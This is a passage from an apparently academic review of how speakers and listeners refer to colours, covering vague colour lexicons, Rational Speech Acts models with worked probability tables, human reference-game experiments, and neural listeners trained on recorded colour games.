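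Variation in the model comes from uncertain borders and from a random choice of words. Theorists disagree about which of the two should be called vagueness. *Explaining vague language* (2024) criticises an account by Lipman that treats vagueness purely as variable use of words for the same observation, and argues that vagueness is part of what the words mean. It also argues that a vague word may be the most informative choice for a speaker who is unsure what they saw. That reason hardly applies in a colour game, where the speaker can look at the target for as long as they like.

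McMahan and Stone tested the lexicon on 544,764 trials that they had held back. They compared it with a histogram, which simply counts the answers in small cells of colour space, and with a model that gives each description a typical colour and a spread around it:

| Model | Adjustable numbers | Actual description ranked first | Actual description in top five | Perplexity of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
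| Uncertain thresholds | 15,751 | 39.55% | 69.80% | 13.61 |
| Histogram | 315,669 | 39.40% | 71.89% | 14.41 |
| Typical colours | 5,803 | 39.05% | 69.25% | 14.14 |

The lexicon is only slightly better at naming a colour on its own than a model that gives each word a typical colour and a spread, although that model was much worse at predicting which colours would receive a given description. The better argument for thresholds is that they make a word either true or false of a colour, so one can work out how likely it is to be true of one colour and false of another.

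Some colour words don't fit well into a single box. "Melon" covers both a reddish orange and a green, presumably because people think of different fruits, and the lexicon captured only the more common use. "Greenish" describes colours on both sides of green but not green itself.

### Choosing a word that fits Y but not Z

A speaker in a game needs a word that applies to the target but not to the distractor. In *Generating and Resolving Vague Color References*, Meo, McMahan and Stone (2014) used an early version of the lexicon to calculate how likely a word is to apply to the target, which they call Y, and not to the distractor, Z.

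Take "yellowish green" and consider only hue. There are three cases:

| Position of the colours | What the thresholds must do | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Y and Z are both greener than typical, and Z is further out | The upper threshold falls between them | 0.74 − 0.05 = 0.69 |
| Y is too green and Z is too yellow to be typical | The upper threshold includes Y and the lower one excludes Z | 0.74 × (1 − 0.38) = 0.46 |
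| Y is typical and Z is borderline | One threshold excludes Z | 1 − 0.38 = 0.62 |

When both colours are on the same side, any threshold that includes Z also includes Y, so the calculation subtracts Z's probability from Y's. When they are on opposite sides, two separate thresholds must fall in the right places, so their probabilities multiply. A typical Y is included wherever the thresholds fall, so only Z matters. The borderline Y in the top row scores higher than the typical Y in the bottom row because its distractor is much easier to exclude.

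For three dimensions, Meo and colleagues use the formula A × (B − C). A is the product of Y's φ values in the dimensions where Y and Z are borderline on opposite sides, B is the product of Y's other φ values, and C is the product of all three of Z's. The formula is exact only if Z never fits the word better than Y in a dimension where they are on the same side. Otherwise, it can undervalue the word. Suppose Y has the better hue (0.9 against 0.3), Z has the better saturation (1 against 0.5), and both are typical in value. The formula gives 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15. But the thresholds include Y with probability 0.45 and both colours with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the right answer is 0.30.

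Meo and colleagues multiply the result by the word's availability, which explains why speakers switch from "green" to "lime green" as two colours become more similar. In an invented example, "green" has an availability of 0.30 and fits the target perfectly, while "lime green" has an availability of 0.02 and fits it to degree 0.9.

| Distractor | Fit of "green" to it | Score of "green" | Fit of "lime green" to it | Score of "lime green" |
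|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.018 |
| Bluish green | 0.60 | 0.120 | 0 | 0.018 |
| Another green | 0.97 | 0.009 | 0.10 | 0.016 |

The speaker strongly prefers "green" until both colours are well inside its region. Then hardly any plausible border for "green" falls between them, so the speaker uses the narrower term even though it is rare. The model has no separate rule for starting with basic terms and becoming specific only when necessary.

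This fits the Stanford recordings better than it may seem. Speakers rarely switched to less common colour words in close rounds, but they did add words, and the lexicon stores "lime green" and "pale green" as whole entries alongside "green", without representing that "green" is part of both.

Meo and colleagues tested the method only as a listener, on the four-square scenes of Baumgaertner and colleagues. It chose the intended square in 26 of 29 pairings of a scene with a term. A program that picked the square nearest to a standard RGB value for the word had chosen it in 23. One of the method's three failures was probably the speaker's mistake, since the target was brown and the term was "blueberry". The other two involved terms that were not in the lexicon, "deep grey blue" and "dull salmon pink". In the hardest scenes, the method got 71% right and people got 78%.

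A lead of three judgements is too small to establish much, and the scenes contained only four target colours. Of the 196 different descriptions in the larger set behind those pairings, the method resolved 152 as written and got 8 wrong. The other 36 were outside its vocabulary. The paper did not numerically test how the method chooses words, which is the part that explains "lime green".

### Putting words together

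A lexicon that stores whole descriptions cannot handle a phrase missing from its training data. *Learning to Generate Compositional Color Descriptions* presents a neural network that writes a description one word at a time, so it can combine what it learned about "faded" from one phrase with what it learned about "teal" from another. The network was trained on the same naming trials as the lexicon and predicted held-out descriptions somewhat better, with a perplexity of 12.58 against the lexicon's 13.61. Its first choice was right 40.22% of the time.

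Part of the gain came from building phrases from words. On the data used to choose between designs, a similar network that treated every description as a single unit had a perplexity of 15.05, compared with 12.35 for the word-by-word version. The coordinates also helped, because the network receives each colour as 54 wave-like functions of its hue, saturation and value, which make irregularly shaped regions easier to learn.

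The improvement in the scores is modest, but the meanings the network learned are more interesting. "Faded teal" never occurred in the training data, but the network gave it the low saturation of "faded" and the hues of "teal". The network also learned meanings for modifiers on their own, such as "light" and "bright". "Light" goes with high lightness but excludes strongly saturated colours, whereas "bright" covers both light colours and saturated ones, so "bright yellow" can describe an ordinary strong yellow and "light yellow" can't. For "greenish", the network learned two separate regions, greenish yellows and greenish blues, with a gap at true green.

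The model also produced fragments such as "robin's" and contradictions such as "reddish green" when it drew descriptions at random. These errors suggest that it had learned which words often go together, but not fully which combinations make sense. Its most likely descriptions were nearly always free of such errors, and a check of 200 of them found none.

The network is flexible, but it gives only the probability that someone will say a phrase, so a low number may mean either that the phrase is false of the colour or that it is rare. In *Analyzing Speaker Strategy in Referential Communication*, McMahan and Stone (2020) restored this distinction. They trained a network to estimate applicability, with availability again as a separate weight, and rescaled the results so that every description, however rare, fits some colours almost perfectly. However, their network again treats descriptions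 as whole units.

### Comparatives as directions

"Lighter" has no fixed region of colour space, because a lighter navy is still dark. Winn and Muresan (2018), in *'Lighter' Can Still Be Dark*, represent a comparative as an arrow in RGB space that starts at a reference colour. Colours further along the arrow have more of the property.

"'Lighter' Can Still Be Dark" had no recordings of people comparing colours, so it derived comparisons from the naming survey. If people call some patches "blue" and others "light blue", the average light blue should be lighter than a blue. This gave 415 combinations of a reference colour, a comparative and a target colour, with 81 different comparatives. A network was then given the reference colour and the comparative, and learned to predict the arrow in colour space from the reference to the target.

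The predicted arrows had an average cosine similarity of 0.65 to the correct ones, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction. The predicted colours were 6.8 units of colour distance from their targets on average. The similarity was only about 0.4 if either the reference or the comparative was new to the network, and −0.21 if both were. The network also did worse with comparatives that name another colour, such as "bluer", than with "lighter".

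One arrow per word can't work in RGB. In an example from *Grounding learning of modifier dynamics* (Han, Schulz and Cohn, 2019), "darker" takes the red (229, 0, 0) to (132, 0, 0), an arrow of −97 in the red channel. That arrow can't darken a pure blue, which has no red to remove. Arrows for "darker" converge on black, so moving each colour part of the way towards black works better. The red moved 42% of the way, and the same rule takes a blue of (0, 0, 200) to about (0, 0, 115). Winn and Muresan's network could in principle adjust the arrow to the reference colour, but Han and colleagues report that this had little effect in practice.

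When Han and colleagues retrained the 2018 network for longer, its average similarity rose to 0.86 and its error fell to 5.6 units. Their own RGB model reached about the same similarity and an error of 5.4, so longer training accounted for most of the improvement over the original scores.

A listener in a colour game often needs much less than this. In one Stanford round that McMahan and Stone reproduce, the speaker typed "the very dull red", the listener asked "lighter or darker", and the speaker answered "lighter". The listener could see the patches and only had to order them by lightness.

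The size of the step matters when the listener has to produce a colour. Loyola and colleagues asked a language model, Qwen3-14B, to make colours "a little", "somewhat" or "much" more red. Its typical steps were 1.1, 6.8 and 76.3 CIELAB units, which are in the right order, but "much" would overshoot most targets. Degree words evidently don't have a fixed distance, at least for this model, since "much" lighter or darker produced a step of only about 30 units. When the program giving the instructions chose each phrase according to these measured steps, the model's average error fell from 12.36 to 6.86 units.

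### Does context move the border?

There are two ways to explain how "blue" can single out one of three bluish patches. On the threshold view, the players settle on a border for "blue" that includes the target and excludes the other two patches for this round. On the inference view, "blue" keeps its usual meaning and may be true of all three, and the listener finds the target by working out what the speaker probably intended.

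McMahan and Stone (2020) compare the two views on the Stanford recordings, using the same word meanings for both. The threshold speaker scores a word by its fit to the target minus its fit to the best distractor. The inference speaker scores it by the target's share of the total fit, which is the chance that a literal listener picks the target. Both speakers then multiply the score by the word's availability.

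An invented example shows how the choices can differ. Suppose "blue" fits the target to degree 1 and the two distractors to 0.8 and 0.7, while "bright blue" fits the target to 0.9 and each distractor to 0.1. Suppose also that "blue" is three times as available as "bright blue".

| Speaker | "Blue" | "Bright blue" |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | (1 − 0.8) × 3 = 0.60 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80 |
| Inference | (1 / 2.5) × 3 = 1.20 | 0.9 / 1.1 = 0.82 |

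The threshold speaker prefers "bright blue", because few borders for "blue" would exclude the distractors. The inference speaker prefers "blue", because it is easy to say and the target is still the best guess. (The paper's inference speaker also penalises words that fit the target poorly, which doesn't change the choice here.)

Real speakers did both. In a round much like this one, the speaker typed "blue". The inference model had given that word a probability of 0.67, and the threshold model 0.24. In another round, the speaker typed "bright green" where plain "green" would probably have worked. The threshold model had given "bright green" a probability of 0.65, and the inference model 0.18.

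To see which pattern was more common, McMahan and Stone took 23,801 messages that were the only one in their round and matched an entry in the lexicon. They added a conservative speaker, who prefers words that are clearly true of the target and clearly false of the distractors. These are the results for the test messages, grouped by the model that predicted each message best:

| Best prediction | Share of messages | Listener correct, far | Split | Close |
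|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 59% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Threshold | 28% | 98% | 93% | 87% |
| Inference | 7% | 89% | 79% | 76% |
| Threshold model gives zero | 6% | 44% | 57% | 59% |

Most messages don't help decide between the two views, because a cautious speaker would have sent them anyway. The rest don't consistently favour either view. The threshold model does better on more individual messages, but on its own it predicted the test messages no better than a model of a speaker who ignores the distractors (a perplexity of 13.32 against 13.28), while the inference model reached 12.49. A mixture of strategies predicted them best, with a perplexity of 11.30 and weights of 0.46 on inference and 0.33 on thresholds.

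Neither view easily explains the bottom row, where the words fitted a distractor at least as well as the target, according to the lexicon. McMahan and Stone take this as a strong sign that people differ in what they mean by the words. The models use one set of meanings for everybody, so a speaker who means something unusual by "red" appears to have an unusual strategy. Having the same people name single colours before they play would help to distinguish unusual meanings from unusual strategies.

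A follow-up question could test the views more directly. After a speaker has successfully called the brightest of three blues "blue", an experimenter could ask both players whether the other two patches are blue too. They should say no if they have moved the border of "blue" and yes if they have only made an inference. The question needs careful wording because it may itself prompt the players to return to the everyday border.

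An experimenter could also look for after-effects. If two players have agreed to count a borderline turquoise as blue, the threshold view suggests that they will be more likely to call similar colours blue in the next few rounds, even with new distractors, while a fixed meaning gives no reason to expect this. The experiment would have to keep the number of blue patches constant, since the dot experiments show that the border can shift simply because blue becomes rarer.

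The cleanest test would change the available words and keep the colours the same. Both players could work from a word list that includes "teal" in only some rounds. A listener who only looks for a border between the patches should understand "blue" the same way with either list, but one who considers why the speaker didn't say "teal" should be less likely to pick the teal patch when "teal" was on the list.

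## Inferring the target from what the speaker could have said

A listener who wonders why the speaker said "blue" and not "teal" needs to estimate how likely the speaker was to use each word for each colour. Rational Speech Acts (RSA) models get these probabilities from a pragmatic speaker, who picks words that would help a literal listener identify the target. The pragmatic listener then uses them to infer the target from the word the speaker chose.

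### The three equations

In the version that Monroe and colleagues use, the literal listener L₀ rules out every colour that the message doesn't fit:

L₀(t | u) ∝ ℒ(u, t) × P(t)

Here t is a colour in the context and u is a message. ℒ(u, t) is 1 if the message is true of the colour and 0 if it is false, though graded fits like those for the cup and the jug can also be used. P(t) is the prior, the probability that t is the target before anyone has spoken. The sign ∝ means that the listener divides the results by their total so the probabilities add up to 1.

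The pragmatic speaker S₁ knows the target and scores each message by how well it would guide the literal listener:

S₁(u | t) ∝ exp(α log L₀(t | u) − κ(u))

The pragmatic listener L₁ hears the message and applies Bayes' rule:

L₁(t | u) ∝ S₁(u | t) × P(t)

The parameter α sets how reliably the speaker picks the most informative message. Suppose one word would lead the literal listener to the target every time and another only half the time. The speaker uses the two equally often when α is 0, uses the better word twice as often as the other when α is 1, and uses it 16 times as often when α is 4.

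The cost κ(u) stands for the effort of producing a message, such as typing a long phrase or thinking of a rare word. A cost of 0.69 halves the message's score, so cost works much like availability in McMahan and Stone's lexicon.

In a colour game the program picks the target at random, so each of three patches should have a prior of one third. But a listener may expect people to talk about the most vivid patch, and a model of that listener needs an uneven prior.

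### "Blue", "teal" and "dull"

Monroe and colleagues illustrate the model with three colours and three words. "Blue" is true of colours 1 and 2, "teal" of colour 2 only, and "dull" of colours 1 and 3. With α at 1, equal priors and no costs, the equations give these percentages:

| | Colour 1 | Colour 2 | Colour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal listener, on "blue" | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Literal listener, on "teal" | 0 | 100 | 0 |
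| Literal listener, on "dull" | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Speaker's use of "blue" for this colour | 50 | 33 | 0 |
| Speaker's use of "teal" for this colour | 0 | 67 | 0 |
| Speaker's use of "dull" for this colour | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Pragmatic listener, on "blue" | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Pragmatic listener, on "teal" | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Pragmatic listener, on "dull" | 33 | 0 | 67 |

Each of the listener's rows adds up to 100 across the colours, and the speaker's figures add up to 100 down each column. For colour 2, "teal" would always lead the listener to the right colour and "blue" would do so half the time, so the speaker says "blue" a third of the time. For colour 1, "blue" and "dull" are equally likely to work, so the speaker says "blue" half the time. A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" gives colour 1 a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.33), or 60%.

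With α at 4, the speaker says "blue" for colour 2 about 6% of the time (1 in 17). When the listener hears "blue", the probability of colour 1 rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.06), or 89%. The figures for "dull" stay the same, because colour 3 has no other word and colour 1 has two equally good ones.

If "teal" drops out of the vocabulary, the preference for colour 1 reverses. The speaker now has to say "blue" for colour 2 every time but still says it only half the time for colour 1, so the listener gives colour 1 a probability of 33% and colour 2 67%, whatever the value of α. Adding "teal" to the players' word list, without changing the colours or the meaning of "blue", should therefore raise the share of listeners who choose colour 1 from 33% to at least 60% if α is 1 or more.

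Giving a word a high cost can have a similar effect to removing it. If "teal" has a cost of 0.69 and α is 1, the speaker says "blue" and "teal" equally often for colour 2, and the listener returns to 50/50. At higher values of α, the result depends on which paper's formula is used. Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2015), in *Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference*, multiply the cost by α as well, which keeps the listener at 50/50. Monroe and colleagues don't, and their formula gives 82/18 when α is 4.

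### Frank and Goodman's bets

In *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, Frank and Goodman (2012) tested the model on sets of three objects that varied in two features, such as colour and shape. According to the paper's supplementary materials, 745 people took part online, and each judged one set by placing bets that had to add up to 100.

One group of 206 people bet on which of two words they would use for a marked object. A second group of 263 learned that someone had used a word such as "blue" and bet on which object the person meant. The remaining 276 participants made the same bet, knowing only that the speaker had used a word they didn't know. Frank and Goodman used this last group's bets as the prior, because they showed which objects people expect others to talk about.

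They set α to 1 and gave every word the same cost, so the speaker chooses each true word with probability inversely proportional to the number of objects it fits. If the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, "circle" fits one object and "blue" fits two. A speaker referring to the blue circle therefore prefers "circle" by two to one, as with "teal" and "blue". With equal priors, a listener who hears "blue" should again favour the blue square by 60 to 40.

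The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the speakers' bets and at 0.99 with the listeners'. Without the predictions of 0 and 100, which test little more than whether people know the words, the correlation for listeners was 0.87. The prior alone correlated with the listeners' bets at only 0.19.

### Do listeners reason this way in a single round?

A high correlation over all the sets doesn't show that listeners thought about the speaker, because few of the sets required it. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues calculate in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* (2021) that the word singled out one object in about a third of the items, and that reasoning could not resolve the ambiguity in another 40%. Reasoning about the speaker could identify one object as the best choice in only about 17%.

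Sikos and colleagues ran three new single-round experiments and compared RSA with a literal listener that used the same kind of measured prior. In the first, with 3,374 people, the literal listener's predictions correlated with the choices at 0.89 and RSA's at 0.87. Excluding predictions of 0 and 100, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.52. The low correlation between the prior and the bets in the 2012 study is therefore misleading, because the prior does not account for which objects the word rules out.

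The critical sets had the same structure as Frank and Goodman's example, such as a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot. A pragmatic listener should pick the blue boot on hearing either "blue" or "boot". These are the shares of listeners who did:

| Word | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue" | 49% | 64% | 61% |
| "Boot" | 46% | 45% | 37% |

In the third experiment, participants were told that they had to help disarm a bomb. They rated the task as more engaging, but their choices were no more pragmatic.

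Most of these listeners made little use of the speaker's choice of word, though it would have helped them identify the target. In the first experiment, speakers said "blue" for the blue boot 32% of the time and for the blue mitt only 6% of the time. By Bayes' rule, with equal priors, a listener who knew those rates would give the blue boot a probability of 84% on hearing "blue". The same calculation gives 87% for "boot".

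Sikos and colleagues found pragmatic choices in only 2 of 24 conditions, both with colour words. They suggest that people expect a noun when someone names an object, so a lone adjective may prompt them to think harder about why the speaker chose it. If so, the result may not apply to games with colour patches, where people expect a colour word.

Listeners sometimes relied on salience rather than on what the speaker was likely to say. When the set was two identical blue boots and a blue mitt, 79% of listeners took "blue" to mean the mitt, although a speaker who meant the mitt could have said "mitt". Among people who heard only something incomprehensible, 69% also chose the mitt.

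### How many steps people take

Longer games give people a chance to work out a strategy. In *Reasoning in Reference Games*, Franke and Degen (2016) had people play 66 rounds as the listener, with pictures of monsters and robots and a fixed list of four messages. Some rounds were structured like the "dull" problem and others like the "blue" problem.

The "dull" problem is easier because a listener can solve it by imagining a speaker who picks true words at random. Such a speaker always says "dull" for colour 3 but only half the time for colour 1. This doesn't work for "blue", because colours 1 and 2 have two true words each, so the random speaker would say "blue" equally often for both. The listener has to realise that a helpful speaker would prefer "teal" to "blue" for colour 2.

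The 51 listeners in the analysis made the pragmatic choice in 77% of the easier rounds and 57% of the harder ones. Guessing between two objects would give 50%. FORRT's *Reasoning in Reference Games*, an entry in a database of replications, records one successful repeat of the study, with smaller effects.

The averages hide large differences between people. Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, tested 254 people with coloured shapes and again found a mixture. Duff, Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, give these estimates of its make-up:

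| Pattern of choices | Franke and Degen | Mayn and Demberg |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses on both problems | 30% | 34% |
| Solves only the "dull" problem | 56% | 26% |
| Solves both | 14% | 40% |

People who scored higher on tests of logical reasoning and of understanding other people's minds made more pragmatic choices. Mayn and Demberg found no evidence that working memory mattered.

A pattern of choices doesn't show how a player arrived at it. When Mayn and Demberg asked players to explain their choices, one had chosen red because it was "a brighter colour", and another had chosen a circle because the paint splash in the message looked round. The middle group may not be imagining a random speaker. In an earlier study that Mayn and Demberg describe, people who knew that the speaker was a simple program picking true messages took those messages literally, even in the easier rounds.

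Duff and colleagues propose that players start with an easy strategy and try a more demanding one only when the first fails. In their experiment, people who were more persistent in looking for solutions generally made more pragmatic choices. This would explain why listeners show so little pragmatic reasoning in single-round games, since one round gives them no chance to learn that guessing works badly. The proposal fits less well with Franke and Degen's finding that their listeners did not improve over 66 rounds.

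### Who supplies the alternatives

Monroe and colleagues chose the three words in their example for the sake of illustration, and one more word can undo the result. Suppose the speaker also knows "navy", which is true only of colour 1. Each of the first two colours now has a perfect word of its own, and "blue" no longer favours colour 1:

| Speaker's vocabulary | Colour 1 on "blue", α = 1 | Colour 1 on "blue", α = 4 |
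|---|---|---|
| "Blue", "teal", "dull" | 60% | 89% |
| "Blue", "dull" | 33% | 33% |
| "Blue", "teal", "dull", "navy" | 43% | 49% |

This is a numerical form of the objection to Grice about "some" and "several". Assigning each word a cost partly answers it, because an alternative that is hard to produce then counts for less. With α at 1, the preference for colour 1 returns if the cost of "navy" is above 0.69 and the cost of "teal" is zero. But the modeller has to justify these costs, ideally by measuring how readily speakers produce each word in other rounds. Choosing them to fit the listeners' choices would make the argument circular.

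The same problem complicates the single-round experiments, where speakers could pick only one word but a listener might imagine that they could have said "blue square" or "blue circle". If the model includes such phrases, the expected preference for the blue square on hearing "blue" falls from 60% to 56% when α is 1, and from 89% to 65% when α is 4. Some listeners who seemed to be guessing may therefore have been considering more alternatives than the experimenter had in mind. That can't explain why "boot" produced even fewer pragmatic choices than "blue", since the calculation is the same for both words.

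Franke and Degen displayed the four permitted messages in every round, so there was no uncertainty about what the speaker could have said. This makes the model's predictions precise, but it can't show which alternatives people think of for themselves. When speakers type freely, the model's equation for the speaker requires a sum over every possible message. Monroe and colleagues approximated this sum by drawing a few likely descriptions from a program trained on human messages.

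### When the speaker may not know the word

Basic RSA also assumes that both players have the same lexicon and know it. If the speaker doesn't know "teal", or would never use it for that greenish blue, the listener can't infer anything about the target from its absence.

One reply is to make the listener uncertain about the speaker's lexicon. Bergen and colleagues add this to RSA and call it lexical uncertainty. Both players start out unsure what the words mean and infer the meanings as part of working out the message. Smith, Goodman and Frank, in *Learning and using language via recursive pragmatic reasoning about other agents*, similarly model learners who assume that they and their partners are approximating one shared lexicon.

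In the colour example, suppose the listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the speaker has the word "teal". With α at 1, a speaker who has the word says "blue" for colour 2 a third of the time, and one who lacks it always says "blue". The listener therefore expects to hear "blue" 67% of the time for colour 2, compared with 50% for colour 1, so on hearing "blue" the listener now gives colour 2 a 57% chance of being the target and colour 1 a 43% chance. Colour 1 becomes the more likely target only if the listener is more than 75% sure that the speaker has "teal". With α at 4, that threshold falls to a little over 53%.

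The listener can also learn from the outcome. If the speaker says "blue" and the target turns out to be colour 2, the listener who started at 50% should lower the chance that this speaker has "teal" to 25% (again with α at 1). The listener should then interpret the same speaker's next "blue" differently.

People seem to take the speaker into account in this way. In *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, participants were more likely to take an ambiguous message literally when they believed it came from a child rather than an adult. The experiment varied how well participants thought the speaker could reason, but listeners might make the same allowance for a speaker with a small vocabulary.

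### What α measures

The value of α depends on the task and on the rest of the model, so it can't be read simply as a measure of how rational a person is. Frank and Goodman set it to 1. Monroe and colleagues' neural version of the model worked best with 0.544. For Franke and Degen's players, the best values were 2.53 when they spoke and 1.60 when they listened.

The last two figures fit the idea of a trait especially poorly. In the listener's equation, α describes the speaker the listener has in mind, so listeners who judged speakers correctly should have had the speakers' value. The listeners' lower figure could mean that they trusted speakers too little, but it could equally come from averaging over people who reason differently. If half of a group take "blue" literally and the other half reason with α at 4, about 70% of their choices will be colour 1. A single listener with α at about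 1.85 would produce the same percentage, even though nobody in the group reasons with that value.

To treat α as a trait, an experimenter would have to estimate it for the same people in two different games and find that those with high values in one also had high values in the other. Until then, it is safer to treat α as a constant chosen to fit a particular model to particular data.

### What deeper reasoning gains

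The equations allow further rounds of reasoning beyond the pragmatic listener. A second speaker can choose words for that listener, a third listener can interpret that speaker, and so on. In the "blue" example with α at 1, the probability of colour 1 rises from 60% to 69% and then 75% over the next two rounds. Several researchers had conjectured that every extra round would improve communication.

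Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, proved that it need not. They showed that each step of the recursion raises the following quantity, or at least never lowers it:

G = H(U | M) + α × E[V]

E[V] is the expected utility, which is high when the listener gives the target a high probability and the messages have a low cost. H(U | M) is the speaker's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the wording is once we know the target. Zaslavsky and colleagues interpret low entropy as effort, since it takes care to choose words less randomly. This effort is separate from the cost of a long or rare message. The recursion therefore balances informativeness against effort, and α sets their relative weight.

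When the listener updates, the speaker's wording stays fixed, so the whole gain is an increase in utility. A speaker update can lower utility, as long as entropy rises enough to make up for it.

A small example shows this happening. Suppose "blue" fits colour 1 to degree 0.9 and colour 2 to degree 0.1, and "green" fits them the other way round. With equal priors and no costs, each round of reasoning raises the listener's odds to the power α. The odds on hearing "blue" start at 9 to 1, so if α is 0.5 they fall to 3 to 1, the square root of 9. The table gives the listener's probability for colour 1 on hearing "blue":

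| α | Literal listener | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 75% | 63% | 57% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 98.8% | 99.98% | Almost 100% |

Zaslavsky and colleagues prove that α = 1 is the turning point whenever meanings are graded, there are as many messages as candidates, all candidates are equally likely and messages take no effort to produce. The best balance is for the speaker to talk at random and the listener to learn nothing when α is below 1, and a perfect code with one message for each candidate when it is above 1. If meanings are strictly true or false, the listener can still learn something when α is low, because the speaker cannot use words that are false.

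The tuned α of 0.544 in Monroe and colleagues' model lies below the turning point. It may have worked best partly because a low α also makes the judgements of an overconfident literal listener less extreme, so the low value doesn't necessarily mean that their speakers were careless.

More rounds of reasoning don't bring the model closer to people's choices either. Zaslavsky and colleagues compared it with choices from an experiment by Vogel and colleagues, which used faces with hats, glasses and moustaches. The words and faces had the same structure as the "blue", "teal" and "dull" example. RSA fitted best after one round with α at 0.9, where the correlation was 0.98, and its fit eventually got worse with more rounds.

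Zaslavsky and colleagues also object that rewarding entropy encourages the speaker to vary the wording for no reason. When they added a word that was true of every candidate and set α to 0.5, the RSA speaker used all the words almost equally often. Their alternative, RD-RSA, comes from rate–distortion theory, the part of information theory that studies how far a message can be compressed before it loses too much. RD-RSA minimises the information the wording carries about the target, weighed against utility. Its speaker favours words it already uses often, and in the same test it used only the word that was true of every candidate.

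On the faces data, RD-RSA did about as well as RSA, with a correlation of 0.97 at α = 1.2 and five rounds of reasoning, so listeners' choices don't yet distinguish the two models. Repeated descriptions by the same speaker might do so. If "dark blue" and "navy" would identify a target equally well and take the same effort to say, RSA predicts that the speaker will keep alternating between them, while RD-RSA also allows a speaker to settle on one.

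## Training neural speakers and listeners on recorded games

The RSA equations need a list of the messages a speaker might send and a rule for how well each fits each colour. An experimenter can write both by hand for "blue", "teal" and "dull", but not when players can type whatever they like. In 2017, Monroe and colleagues trained neural networks on the Stanford recordings to supply both. Other researchers have since used the same recordings to train listeners with reasoning built into the training, and speakers that learn to be informative without considering alternatives.

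### The base listener and the base speaker

The base listener reads the message before it looks at any patch. It turns each word into a list of 100 numbers and feeds these lists one at a time into an LSTM, a network that updates a running summary as it reads. From the final summary it computes a centre μ and a matrix Σ, which together describe a region of colour space. It then scores each patch:

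score = −(f − μ)ᵀ Σ (f − μ)

Here f is the patch's colour, recoded using the 54 wave-like functions from *Learning to Generate Compositional Color Descriptions*. The score is normally highest at the centre of the region, and Σ sets how fast it falls in each direction, so a region can be wider in some directions than in others. To get probabilities, the listener exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentiated scores. Scores of −1, −3 and −6, for example, become about 88%, 12% and less than 1%.

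Monroe and colleagues trained the base speaker to predict what human speakers had typed, given all three colours in the context. One LSTM encodes the colours into a summary, always taking the target last so that the order marks which colour to describe. A second LSTM generates the message one word at a time, using this summary and the previous word.

The training set contains 15,665 recorded rounds, the development set 15,670 and the final test set 15,659. All the rounds played by the same pair are in the same set.

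### Sampling alternatives and blending listeners

The base speaker can also serve as a listener through Bayes' rule. If each colour is equally likely to be the target before the message is seen, this listener favours the colour for which the base speaker gives the message the highest probability.

The pragmatic listener follows the RSA equations, with the base listener replacing the literal one. Instead of every possible message, the program considers 25 alternatives: the real message and eight drawn from the base speaker for each of the three patches. A message that the base speaker favours can be drawn several times, and each draw counts, which partly stands in for availability. Because the result varies slightly with the draw, the program repeats the procedure eight times and averages the results, using 192 sampled messages per decision.

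Monroe and colleagues also blended the listeners. For each patch, they raised each listener's probability to a power and multiplied the results, then rescaled the products to add up to 1 across the patches. Suppose one listener favours patch A over patch B by 9 to 1 and another favours B by 4 to 1. With both powers at one half, the blend favours A by 1.5 to 1, because the more confident listener has more influence. The full blend combines two smaller blends, one of the base listener with the speaker-derived listener and one of the base listener with the pragmatic listener.

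### Results on the Stanford recordings

These are the results on the development data:

| Listener | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 83.30% | 1.73 |
| Speaker-derived | 80.51% | 1.59 |
| Pragmatic | 83.95% | 1.51 |
| Base and speaker-derived | 84.72% | 1.47 |
| Base and pragmatic | 83.98% | 1.50 |
| Full blend | 84.84% | 1.45 |
| People | 90.40% | – |

On the test data, the base listener scored 85.08%, the full blend 86.98% and people 91.08%. The blend thus closed about a third of the gap between the base listener and people, though only about a fifth on the development data. The gains came mainly in split and close rounds.

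Guessing would score 33%, so the base listener, which interprets the words without seeing the patches, had already closed about 90% of the gap between guessing and human performance. Better use of context could raise its score by only six percentage points before reaching human performance.

Including the pragmatic listener also added little to the blend's performance. On the development data, adding the speaker-derived listener to the base listener brought 1.42 of the 1.54 points gained. Adding the pragmatic listener as well brought the other 0.12, which is about 19 rounds in 15,670 and not statistically significant. Pragmatic reasoning did help significantly when Monroe and colleagues applied it to the base listener alone, so the two additions probably correct many of the same mistakes. The speaker-derived listener, unlike the base listener, takes the context as input, and it was also trained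 on a different task. We can't tell from these results which difference matters more.

### Two rounds in which the listeners disagree

In one development round, the patches were a fairly typical blue (the target), a bright cyan and a purplish brown, and the speaker typed "blue". The base listener gave the cyan a probability of 91%, perhaps because such a saturated colour activates parts of the network very strongly. Monroe and colleagues show how the pragmatic listener corrects this, using only two sampled messages per patch to keep the example small. All figures are percentages:

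| Message | Base listener picks target | Base listener picks cyan | Pragmatic speaker's use for target | Pragmatic speaker's use for cyan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 9 | 91 | 41 | 19 |
| "true blue" | 11 | 89 | 47 | 19 |
| "light blue" | <1 | >99 | 5 | 20 |
| "bright blue" | <1 | >99 | 2 | 20 |
| "brightest" | <1 | >99 | <1 | 20 |
| "red" | <1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "purple" | <1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Almost no messages lead the base listener to the target, so a speaker who meant the target would have to use "blue" or "true blue", while a speaker who meant the cyan would have five good options. "Blue" is therefore evidence for the target, and the pragmatic listener gives the target a probability of 41 / (41 + 19), or 68%.

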